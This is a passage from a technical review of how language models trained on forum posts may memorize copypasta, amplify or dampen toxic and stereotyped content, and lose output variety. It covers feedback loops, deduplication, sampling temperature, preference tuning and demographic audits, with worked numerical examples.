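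The finding about early training may be more relevant. A briefly tuned model might learn that certain topics attract hostility before it learns which discussions of those topics stay friendly. It would then put hostile replies in the wrong threads, but the overall rate of hostile replies could still be right. Hall and colleagues studied only image classification with two labels and said that language modeling needed separate research.

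### When model-written posts return to the training data

If people post a model's output on the forum and a developer later trains on a new copy of the archive, the next model learns partly from the previous one. Suppose each model's toxic share is δ percentage points higher than that of its own training data. Each round adds m human posts and k model-written ones. Taori and Hashimoto proved that if δ doesn't grow over time, the total excess can never be more than:

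δ × (m + k) ÷ m

If s is the eventual excess and model-written posts make up k/(m + k) of the data, the data is already off by s × k/(m + k), and training adds another δ. Solving s = δ + s × k/(m + k) gives the limit, s = δ(m + k)/m. If δ is 2 points, the excess stays below about 2.2 points when a model writes one post in ten, but can reach 10 points when it writes four in five. With no new human posts, the formula sets no limit.

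Kilcher's bots could hardly have started such a loop on their own. Their 30,000 posts are less than 0.1% of the roughly 41 million that /pol/ would receive in a year at its 2016–19 pace.

Whether δ is small depends heavily on how the text is generated. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment, GPT-2 generated 80% of the new text in each round. They compared sampling with beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once and returns the most probable one it finds. After 13 rounds, the toxic share of the text was still 14.5% with sampling but had fallen by about three points to 11.5% with beam search. The average number of quotation marks, a rough measure of repetitive text, rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling but from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Overfitting the model reduced the final beam-search average to 0.8, as one would expect if its output behaved more like random draws from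 the training data.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran similar loops for 20 rounds on text from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia, fine-tuning a fresh small base model in each round. On one Twitter dataset, quality and variety hardly changed when models wrote a sixteenth of the new posts. The losses grew as that share rose to about half, then leveled off. Losses were large on one of the two Reddit datasets and small on the other. Text with a varied vocabulary tended to deteriorate more, and text with varied meanings tended to deteriorate less. If that holds for online subcultures, a forum with many slang words for a few obsessions would be especially prone to these losses.

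The same study tested political extremity directly, using tweets by US senators. Over the rounds of feedback, the shares of extreme left-wing and extreme right-wing tweets fell and the share of neutral ones rose. The average political lean moved toward the center when the original tweets leaned strongly to either side, but a moderate left-wing lean became stronger and a moderate right-wing lean reversed. The test has two limitations: another language model rated the tweets, and what counts as extreme for a senator is mild by the standards of /pol/.

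Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found a different kind of amplification. They repeatedly trained a small model on professional biographies that it had completed from the first 30 tokens of real ones, at a temperature of 0.9. They then had it choose between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician, for real biographies. Over five rounds, a score for the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies rose from 13.18 to 19.38. The model's perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55, but this was measured on each round's training data, much of which the model had written, so it doesn't show that the model became better at predicting human text.

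This test also counted only the model's top choice, so it doesn't show how often stereotypes appeared in the generated text. The increase wasn't consistent. When Proskurina and colleagues restarted from the earlier model in every round, the score ended at 17.92. When they had the model write whole biographies from a few examples and kept training the same model, the score rose to 18.82 in the second round but was back to 13.45 by the fifth.

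## How repeated slogans, copypasta and slurs are memorized

Users of many forums repeatedly post short slogans and copypasta, which are blocks of text that people copy and repost, often with small changes. Language models can memorize such texts and reproduce them word for word or nearly so. A model is far more likely to reproduce a text that appears many times in its training data than one that appears once. This doesn't necessarily mean the model overproduces the repeated text, because the forum's members post it often too.

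### How researchers test for memorization

The usual test for memorization gives the model the start of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) uses a version from earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. The model is given the first 50 tokens and has to produce the next 50 exactly, using greedy generation, which always takes the most likely next token. Another method is to generate a lot of text without a prompt and search the training data for matches. This comes closer to an amplification ratio, because it shows how often the model produces a text without a cue.

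Testing a model with and without a prompt can give very different impressions of how much it has memorized. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on web text. When they prompted it with the first 32 tokens of passages duplicated in the training data, it closely reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. Without a prompt, less than 2% of the tokens it generated belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens.

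A model can score high on the first test without amplifying anything. If someone posts the opening line of a well-known copypasta, other users may well post the rest. If 60% of real replies do so, a model that completes the text 60% of the time has an amplification ratio of 1. With greedy decoding, the same model might complete it every time, for a ratio of 1.67.

Each repeated copy of a text is another chance for training to raise the probabilities of the same tokens in the same order. These gains compound over a long text because the probability of the whole text is the product of its token probabilities. If a model gives each token of a 20-token text a probability of 50%, the probability of the whole text is about one in a million. If extra copies raise each token's probability to 80%, the probability of the whole text rises to about one in 87.

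### Ten copies compared with one

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how the number of copies of a sequence in the training data affects how often a model generates it unprompted. They used models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on large collections of web text. For each 100-character sequence in the training data, they counted its copies and the number of times the models generated it. They then scaled the generation counts to an amount of output equal in size to the training data. On that scale, a model that drew its output at random from the training data would generate a sequence with ten copies ten times.

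A sequence that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that occurred once. If the models had generated sequences in proportion to their number of copies, it would have appeared only ten times as often. Every model showed this disproportionate increase, and sequence length made little difference. The models still generated sequences far less often than they occurred in the training data, especially sequences with few copies.

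These findings are compatible. Suppose a text with one copy in the archive would appear 0.001 times, on average, in an amount of output as large as the archive. A text with ten copies would then appear about once. The ratio of output copies to archive copies is 0.001 for the first text and 0.1 for the second. The repeated text's ratio is a hundred times higher, but the model still produces it at only a tenth of its rate in the archive.

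A model could almost never repeat a particular rant from the archive and still write new rants as often as the forum's members do. Kandpal and colleagues found that only about one in 1,000 of the 100-character spans they generated was a copy, so nearly all of the output was new text. Counting exact matches also misses near-duplicates. If the model changes one word in the middle of a copypasta, a reader will still recognize it, but a search for the exact text won't find it.

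### Relative and absolute over-production

It helps to separate two meanings of "overproduce". A model overproduces a text in the absolute sense if the text's amplification ratio is above 1. It overproduces the text in the relative sense if the text becomes more common compared with other texts, whatever happens to its absolute rate. Here is an invented example with two copypastas:

| Text | Copies in the archive | Copies in an equal amount of output | Amplification ratio |
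|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile copypasta | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Mild copypasta | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |

Both texts appear less often in the model's output than in the archive, and the share of all posts that contain the hostile one falls by half. But the hostile text accounts for 99% of the copies of these two texts in the output, compared with 91% in the archive. Someone who judged the forum by the copypasta in the model's posts would therefore think it less varied and more hostile than it is.

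The effect on toxicity depends on which texts the members repeat most. If the forum's most popular copypasta were harmless and its hostile copypasta were rarely posted, memorization would make the model's copypasta milder.

The 1,000-to-10 result is evidence only of relative over-production. Ordinary training penalizes a model for giving a slogan more than its true probability, so when a model produces a slogan above its base rate, the cause is usually something else, such as the sampling settings or an unrepresentative training sample.

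### Larger models, narrower sampling and extra passes

Kandpal and colleagues compared two language models trained almost identically, one with 117 million parameters and one with 345 million. The larger model reproduced more training sequences at every level of duplication, probably because it fitted the training data better.

They also tried top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens at each step. Smaller values of k led to more exact copies of training text, as did other settings that favor likely text, such as a low temperature. Sequences that appeared only a few times in the training data were rarely reproduced under any setting.

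Top-k sampling can have a large effect on long texts because it acts on every token. Suppose a model is partway through a copypasta and gives each of the next ten tokens a probability of 90%. It finishes the text 35% of the time. If the cutoff removes unlikely alternatives totaling 5% probability at each step, each correct token rises to about 94.7%, and the model finishes the text 58% of the time. If 40% of real users would have finished it, the ratio of the model's completion rate to theirs rises from about 0.9 to 1.5, so the cutoff turns slight attenuation into amplification.

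In Kandpal and colleagues' test, doubling the number of passes over the training data also roughly tripled the expected number of copies at all levels of duplication, so four passes would produce about nine times as many copies as one. The trend can't continue indefinitely under plain sampling, because a model that had memorized its training data perfectly would reproduce each text only at the rate it appears in that data. Extra passes left the relative advantage of repeated texts about the same.

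The effect of a second pass isn't always so clear. Lee and colleagues found that 1.9% of their model's unprompted output was copied after one pass and 1.6% after two. For the models they trained on two deduplicated versions of the data, the share rose slightly with the second pass.

### What fine-tuned models memorize

The models in these experiments learned from general web text. Two studies from November 2026 examine fine-tuning directly.

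Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned models on one million sequences from each of six sources, making a single pass. They didn't count sequences that the model could already complete before fine-tuning. These are the results for Pythia 1.4B, a small open model:

| Source | Sequences memorized |
|---|---|
| General web text | 0.015% |
| Books | 0.053% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.31% |
| Computer code | 2.56% |
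| Chatbot conversations | 4.09% |
| Emails | 4.59% |

Chats were memorized at about 270 times the rate of web text. Borkar and colleagues attribute much of the memorization in chats and emails to duplicated and templated text. For the chats, the number of duplicates and how well the text compresses were enough to predict quite accurately which sequences a model would memorize. None of the six sources was a forum, but a forum full of copypasta may resemble the chats more than the general web text.

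Some texts are easier to learn than others, so the study also compared memorized sequences with unmemorized ones that were about equally easy for the starting model. In one such group of chats, the eight-token strings in the second half of a memorized sequence typically had about 5,100 matches elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with 105 for an unmemorized sequence. This fits the idea that fragments shared with other posts help a model memorize a text.

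Larger models memorized more. The researchers fine-tuned five versions of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on three of the sources. They estimated that a model ten times as large memorizes 2.5 times as many chat sequences and 6.8 times as much web text. With only five model sizes, the chat figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.3 times. The largest model also memorized at least 93% of the sequences that the smallest one did, so a larger model mostly memorizes the same texts plus more.

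In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) controlled the number of copies themselves. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set with 75,000 other examples, including each one between 1 and 50 times. After three passes over the data, they gave the model the text that had preceded each one and asked it to fill in the missing item.

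The number of copies needed varied a lot between models:

- **Gemma 2 2B** produced 47% of the items with five copies and 88% of those with ten.
- **Llama 3.2 1B** produced 16% with five copies, 64% with ten and 95% with twenty.
- **Gemma 3 1B** produced almost none with ten copies, 8% with twenty and 62% with fifty.
- **VaultGemma 1B** produced 6% with twenty copies and 46% with fifty.

Two models reached the halfway mark at ten copies, and a third reached it at fifty, the highest number tested. The fourth came close at fifty. Google had used a privacy technique in VaultGemma's general training that limits the influence of any one sequence, but it didn't protect the new fine-tuning data.

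Each group of items contained different addresses and numbers, so some groups might have been easier to memorize. Noor and colleagues checked this by training Gemma 2 with different numbers of copies of the same 50 items. The model produced none of them with one copy, 36% with five and 90% with ten, so repetition itself made the difference.

These thresholds may not carry over to a large archive. Fifty copies in this experiment were about one in every 1,700 training examples, which would be about 80,000 copies in an archive as large as the one used to train GPT-4chan. The test also gave the model a strong cue, so it measures whether the model can produce an item, not how often it would appear in ordinary posts.

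### Copypasta with altered words

Forum users often change a name or add a joke when they repost a copypasta. The altered versions still help the model memorize the original. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, showed this by planting artificial 100-token passages in 100 books and fine-tuning a model on them. They used the model's probabilities to guess which passages it had trained on. A score of 0.5 means the guesses were no better than chance. The score was 0.59 when each passage appeared once and 0.90 when it appeared ten times. When nine of the ten copies were altered, the score was 0.87 with four tokens changed in each and 0.68 with 32 changed.

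*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) estimated how much an altered copy of a text contributes to memorization compared with an exact copy. Across four models, a copy with 10% of its tokens replaced contributed about 0.60 to 0.65 as much as an exact copy. With half of the tokens replaced, it still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 as much. In one of the models, a copy with a random token inserted after every 20 tokens contributed 0.83 as much as an exact copy.

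Suppose users post a copypasta 200 times unchanged and another 300 times with a different tenth of the words altered each time. If each altered copy contributes 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and the contributions add up, the model trains on the equivalent of 380 exact copies. Removing exact duplicates would leave one unchanged copy and all 300 altered ones, equivalent to about 181 exact copies. This would remove about 40% of the posts, but the model could still easily memorize the text.

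Paraphrases contribute much less to memorization than exact copies. When Shilov and colleagues had three chatbots rewrite the passages, the paraphrases contributed 0.13 to 0.34 as much as an exact copy, and those that shared the most wording with the original contributed the most. Copies with 15% of their tokens replaced at random, which damages the meaning, contributed more than the paraphrases, at 0.43. So a thousand users who express the same conspiracy theory in their own words won't make a model memorize a particular text nearly as well as a thousand users who paste the same paragraph. The model can still learn the theory, as it learns any common subject.

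Near-duplicates also complicate the earlier results on exact copies. In a large public training dataset, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated 100-token sequences also had a near-duplicate with at most four tokens changed. A study that counts only exact copies may therefore overstate their effect on memorization, because near-duplicates contribute to it too. Noor and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using planted items, and they still found that memorization rose steeply with repetition.

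### Slurs and short slogans

A slur is usually a single word and can be common in the archive without being part of any repeated text, so a model doesn't memorize it the way it memorizes a copypasta. Instead, the model learns how likely the slur is in different contexts, as it does for any other word. The argument that training favors correct frequencies therefore applies to slurs, as do the ways real models deviate from those frequencies.

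But memorized text can change how often a slur appears. Suppose 4% of a forum's posts contain a particular slur: 1% are copies of a copypasta that includes it, and 3% are other posts. If the model produces the copypasta twice as often as the forum does and otherwise writes like the forum, about 5% of its posts will contain the slur, which is 1.24 times the forum's rate. If it produces the copypasta half as often, the slur will appear at 0.88 times the forum's rate. A researcher can tell these effects apart by counting slurs separately inside and outside repeated text.

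Short slogans are harder to classify as memorized. A five-word slogan is much shorter than the 100 characters that Kandpal and colleagues usually searched for or the 50 tokens that Borkar and colleagues required. A model may produce it as an ordinary common phrase, so a match may be weak evidence of memorization. The results are a better guide to long copypasta, and applying them to slogans takes some guesswork because most of the evidence here comes from web text, emails, chats or planted strings.

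### Text from outside the forum

Fine-tuning can also bring back text that a model memorized during pretraining. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three commercial-scale models to expand plot summaries into full passages. After being fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models could reproduce long passages from books by more than 30 other authors.

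Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories brought back very little memorized text. Liu and colleagues concluded that training on text similar to the pretraining data restores access to what the model had already memorized. Forum posts are also human writing, and the web data used for pretraining may well contain some of the same copypasta. However, Liu and colleagues trained models to write out book passages from detailed summaries, so their experiment doesn't show that a model tuned on forum posts would start reciting text from other sites.

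If the fine-tuned model produced a slogan that never appears in the forum's archive, this could distort the amplification ratio. The slogan's base rate would be zero, so its own ratio would be undefined. If the slogan were toxic, it would also raise the model's overall toxicity rate, even though the forum's members never wrote it. Searching the archive for phrases that the model repeats would show whether any are missing from it.

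Checking whether the starting model can complete the phrase is less reliable. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of a large Llama model reproduced much of the books they tested, while the instruction-tuned version reproduced little until fine-tuning restored most of the ability. A developer who tested only the instruction-tuned version could wrongly conclude that the model memorized a text from the forum, when it had already memorized that text before fine-tuning.

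### Reducing memorization

The simplest remedy is deduplication, which removes repeated text before training. Lee and colleagues tested two methods, one that removes exact repeats of at least 50 tokens and one that removes whole documents nearly identical to another. Either method reduced the copied share of the model's unprompted output roughly tenfold after one pass through the training data. Kandpal and colleagues compared two of Lee's models, counting longer copied sequences, and found that the model trained on deduplicated data generated about one-twentieth as many different training sequences.

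The choice of deduplication method matters for forum posts because they are short. One of Lee and colleagues' datasets consists of single sentences from news articles, averaging 32 tokens. About 90% were under 50 tokens, too short for the exact method to remove even when they were identical. The exact method flagged 0.76% of the tokens, while the near-duplicate method flagged 4.86% of the sentences. A developer who used the 50-token rule on a forum would leave nearly all slogans and many copypastas in place.

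Altered words can also keep longer texts from being caught by the 50-token rule. In the experiment with planted passages, Shilov and colleagues spaced four changes evenly through each 100-token copy. The longest exact stretch that any two copies shared then averaged about 41 tokens, which is under the limit, but the model memorized the passages almost as well as before.

The share of duplicated text varies too much between sources for a developer to guess it. The near-duplicate method flagged 0.39% of Wikipedia articles, 3.04% of pages in a web dataset and 13.63% of articles in a news dataset, even though the creators of the last two had already tried to remove duplicates. To train a model on a forum, a developer would need to count the repeated posts in that forum's archive, including copies with small changes.

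Deduplication can push a repeated text far below its base rate. If one slogan makes up 1,000 of a forum's 10,000 posts, keeping a single copy reduces it from 10% of the archive to about 0.01%. A model that reproduced the cleaned archive perfectly would produce the slogan at about 0.001 times its original rate. This may misrepresent the community more than modest amplification would have.

A more selective approach is to remove only the texts a model is likely to memorize. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify these texts before fine-tuning. Removing the 10% of chats it rated riskiest reduced memorization from 4.87% to 2.90%, while removing a random 10% reduced it only to 4.54%. For general web text, removing the riskiest 1% eliminated the memorization they measured. Across the sources they tested, removing the riskiest 10% increased perplexity on new text from the same source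 by at most 1.6%, so the models still predicted it about as well.

Other methods change the training process instead of the archive. Goldfish loss omits some tokens from the loss calculation, so the model is never trained to predict them. The model may then diverge from the original text when reproducing a long copypasta. The method is less likely to work on a slogan of only a few words, which may contain no omitted tokens.

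Differentially private training limits how much each example can change the model and adds random noise to the updates. When Noor and colleagues used it, none of their four models produced the planted items, even with 50 copies. But the models became worse at their ordinary tasks. Llama's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%. A forum model trained this way might stop reproducing copypasta but also learn much less of how the community writes.

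## How sampling settings and preference tuning favor typical posts

Even if a model has learned exactly how often each kind of post appears on a forum, its sampling settings can change how often it writes each kind. The usual settings make likely words more likely, and preference tuning can do the same to whole responses. Both favor typical content, not extreme content as such, so on most forums they should make the output milder. Slogans and other formulaic phrases are an important exception.

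### How the settings change the odds

At each step, the model gives every possible next word (strictly, every token) a probability p. Sampling at temperature T changes the probability of word i to:

p_i^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p_j^(1/T) over all words j)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the software squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

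Temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, as the temperature T falls toward zero. Top-k and top-p sampling exclude unlikely words. Top-k keeps a fixed number of words, while top-p, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), keeps more when probability is spread over more words.

Developers have a good reason to use these cutoffs. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from a GPT-2 model without one, the text was less predictable than human writing. It was also often incoherent, because tens of thousands of unsuitable words each had a tiny probability but together came up often. Of the methods the researchers tested, top-p sampling came closest to the predictability of human text.

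Suppose a single word decides whether a reply is hostile or calm, and 30% of real replies in a thread are hostile. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the two probabilities, giving 0.09 and 0.49, and rescales them to sum to 1, so the hostile share falls to about 16%. In a thread where 60% of replies are hostile, it rises to about 69%. Low temperature therefore amplifies whichever style is already in the majority. Even on /pol/, only 37% of posts count as toxic, so low temperature probably reduces hostility more often than it increases it.

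### Why slogans are the exception

Suppose a slogan's first word opens 5% of replies, and 95 other words open 1% each. At T = 0.5, the squared probabilities are 0.0025 for the slogan's first word and 0.0095 for the other words combined, so the slogan's word now opens about 21% of replies. Its share rises because, although rare at first, it was still five times as common as any single alternative.

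The rest of the slogan is nearly certain once the model has written the first word. If each of the four remaining words has a probability of 95%, with one alternative at 5%, the model finishes the slogan 81% of the time at T = 1 and 99% of the time at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore raises the share of replies with the complete slogan from about 4% to 21%, an amplification ratio of 5.

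The table applies other settings to the same examples.

| Setting | Slogan's opening word | Hostile replies, first thread | Hostile replies, second thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no cutoff | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| T = 1.5 | 3% | 36% | 57% |
| T = 0.5 | 21% | 16% | 69% |
| Top-k with k = 40 | 11% | 30% | 60% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 6% | 30% | 60% |
| T = 0.8, top-p of 0.8 | 9% | 26% | 62% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 100% |

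The second-to-last row uses the settings Kilcher suggested for GPT-4chan. They nearly double the slogan's share while slightly reducing hostility in the first thread.

The share of hostile replies can also rise if their wording is more uniform than that of calm replies. Suppose the 30% of replies that are hostile begin with one of three words, each with a 10% share of all replies, while the calm replies begin with 70 different words at 1% each. At T = 0.5, the hostile share rises to 81%. A developer could check whether hostile posts in the archive share their openings more often than other posts do.

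Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave a phrase a higher probability each time it appeared, and that decoding methods that seek the most probable text often produced repetitive loops. If a forum model writes several posts in one thread, using a slogan in one post may make it more likely to appear in later ones. Forum members also copy one another, so a fair test would compare how often slogans recur within the model's threads and within real ones.

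### Sharpening words and sharpening whole posts

Temperature acts word by word, not on whole posts. Suppose the slogan in the example is always completed once it begins, while each of the 95 other openings leads to 100 equally likely posts. The slogan then has a probability of 5%, and each of the 9,500 other posts has a probability of 0.01%. Squaring the probabilities one word at a time makes the slogan 21% of the output, while squaring the probabilities of whole posts would make it about 96%.

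*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that sharpening the distribution over whole texts generally gives different results from sampling at low temperature. Whole-text sharpening favors a word that leads to a few very likely continuations, while low temperature can favor a word with many unlikely ones. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the gap depends on how predictable the text is after each candidate word. Slogans are among the most predictable kinds of text, so whole-text sharpening can raise their probability much more than low temperature does. Preference tuning, like whole-text sharpening, works on whole responses.

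### How preference tuning sharpens the output

In preference tuning, people rate or compare responses, and the developer trains the model to earn a high reward, a number that stands for how much raters would like a response. A penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, which is the version from before this stage. The best achievable result gives each response y a probability proportional to:

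(probability of y under the reference model) × exp(reward of y ÷ β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the reward change the model's replies more. Suppose a reference model's replies are 30% hostile and 70% polite, and raters' preference for politeness gives polite replies a reward 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of a polite reply by e², or about 7.4, and the hostile share falls to about 5%.

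That change comes from what raters think of hostility, but raters also tend to like familiar text, which sharpens the whole distribution. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models this by adding α times the logarithm of the response's probability under the reference model to the reward. This raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. For responses of equal quality, relative probabilities depend only on the reference probabilities raised to that power. If α equals β, the power is 2, the same squaring of whole responses that gave the slogan 96% of the output. An assistant's raters would presumably mark down an abusive slogan, so the stock phrases that gain are more likely to be polite ones.

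Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from a public dataset of ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. These values can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log probability per token and the formula uses the total for the response. Raters may also have preferred some typical responses because they were clearer, which a correctness score wouldn't capture.

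Training on example responses also reduces variety, and can reduce it more than preference tuning does. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poem continuations from Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B, at successive stages of training. Its diversity score fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after training on example responses, then to 10.8% after preference tuning.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that how much variety each training stage removes depends on the training data. They tested versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. Training on reasoning examples from just two other models removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning, and preference tuning then removed only 4%. Another version continued from that first stage with examples from more sources, which reduced the loss to 38%,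 but preference tuning then removed another 23%. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the original variety.

The loss can be hard to see in the wording. On story prompts, the reasoning version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A forum model built on such an assistant might express the same few opinions in many ways, and a researcher who counted only repeated phrases would miss the repetition.

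### How similar chatbots' answers are

Researchers call this narrowing toward a few typical answers "mode collapse." Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured it on 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. In the main comparison, 25 models each answered every request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between answers exceeded 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Average similarities between different models' answers were 0.71 to 0.82.

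Answers to unrelated requests are an easy baseline to exceed, because any two answers to the same request share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, about 61% exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So some convergence remains, but much less than the original baseline implied.

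Neither study has a human base rate. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. In a set of answers from Jiang's team, 90.2% did. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so the models could be imitating human writing accurately. The amplification ratio for the second set would be about 1 if 90% of people also chose a river, and about 2 if 45% did. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

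### Audits of caste, religion, race and gender

Two audits do compare chatbots' output with real-world base rates, taken from official population figures. But these figures describe people rather than training text, so the audits can't separate the effect of sharpening from the effect of lopsided training data.

Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They used a temperature of 1, which does not sharpen the model's output distribution. When the prompt simply asked for a story that mentioned caste, the "General" castes, which fall outside the government's categories for disadvantaged groups, were heavily overrepresented. In stories about births and deaths, their share was 23 to 57 percentage points above their share of the state's population. The share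 of Hindu stories also exceeded the Hindu share of the population in every state.

Seth and colleagues suggest a winner-take-all effect, in which a small advantage in the training data becomes near-total dominance in the output. They point out that Muslims almost never appeared in the output, even though they are 14% of India's population and a lot of text about them exists. That is reasonable evidence of sharpening for religion, though nobody outside OpenAI can check the training data. For caste, sharpening the population shares can't be the whole explanation, because the study's national figures put the General castes at only about 31% of the population and the "Other Backward Classes" at 35%. The training text probably favored the General castes already.

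But when the researchers showed GPT-4 its earlier stories and asked for another, the General castes fell below their population share in birth stories from Rajasthan and Odisha. Marriages between caste groups were also more common in the stories than in reality in all four states. Seth's team suggests that the model may choose the castes of the bride and groom separately. If three groups were equally common and couples formed at random, two thirds of marriages would be mixed, so choosing separately would greatly exaggerate how often people marry across caste lines.

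The other audit, *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 1.5 million fictional workers in 41 US occupations. For DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, every profile in the typical occupation had the same gender. The most common gender made up 99% of profiles for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini 2.5. The real workforce is much more mixed.

However, in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the fictional workers belonged to the gender that is the minority in that job. Women are 15% of US engineers but were 78% of Gemini's fictional engineers. Sharpening the real proportions could only have lowered women's share. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute such reversals to developers' efforts to make the output more diverse.

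The results on race also don't show a simple exaggeration of majorities. White workers, the majority in most of the occupations, were underrepresented by an average of 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. Gemini's overall racial variety was close to the real workforce's, yet 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic. A model can therefore roughly match the real level of variety overall and still stereotype particular groups.

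### Which forum models this affects

A base model fine-tuned on raw posts, such as GPT-4chan, has had no preference tuning. Its sampling settings can still favor typical words, but raters' preference for familiar or polite text has not shaped its weights, so the results for chatbots are weak evidence about how it behaves.

An assistant's output distribution is often already narrow before a developer fine-tunes it on the same posts, and how much of that narrowness remains afterward depends partly on the amount of data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers to a question match by the chance that two people's answers match. A result of 2 means that the model effectively chooses among half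 as many answers as people do.

Three of the four models began with typical values between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 training examples, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller datasets sometimes moved a model away from the human level. The model that began closest to it rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. Forum posts can differ in far more ways than multiple-choice answers, so a forum model may need many more than 3,000 examples.

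In the study, the models were also fine-tuned on people's solutions to programming problems. Two of the models began with more variety than the human programs and two with less, and training moved all four toward the human level. Skobelev and colleagues proved that the gap between the two matching chances can't exceed the square root of KL(p‖q), the extra loss from the model's errors. For example, if that extra loss is 0.0004, the gap is at most 2 percentage points. Fine-tuning therefore has no built-in tendency toward mode collapse, and a model that learns its training data well enough must match the variety in that data.

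A model can match a forum's variety without matching its content. If 30% of a forum's replies are hostile and 70% are calm, two random replies are of the same kind 58% of the time. The figure is also 58% for a model that writes 70% hostile replies and 30% calm ones, although its amplification ratio for hostility is 2.3.

### Restoring variety

The simplest remedy is to sample at a temperature near 1 with a mild cutoff, which removes most of the distortion from sampling but not the narrowing from training. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, which examined book reviews and computer code, found that changing the sampling or the prompt wasn't enough, and suggested that the cause lies in the models' alignment training. Raising the temperature above 1 adds variety but can also amplify hostile content. In the earlier table, T = 1.5 raises hostile replies in the first thread from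 30% to 36%.

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts its cutoff to the model's confidence at each step. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. This result is weak evidence about other sampling methods, since Schaeffer and colleagues point to a reanalysis of min-p's original human evaluations that found no gain in diversity.

Changing the prompt can help more. Schaeffer's team tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, such as asking for one from an unexpected domain, on 12 topics and 15 models. All five made the answers more spread out by most measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

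*Verbalized Sampling* tests a method of the same name, which prompts a model for several responses and a probability for each. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as an ordinary request. After preference tuning, Tulu 3 kept about 67% of the base model's diversity with the method, compared with 24% without it. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, the method also brought models' donations closer to those of real people. The benefit may not come from the probabilities, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes worse.

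These prompts suit assistants better than a base model tuned on raw posts, which may continue the request as if it were another post. More varied output can also still misrepresent how often each kind of post appears. One version of the prompt asks only for responses with a probability below 10%. If a forum's most extreme posts are among its rarest, that version could produce them much more often than they appear on the forum.

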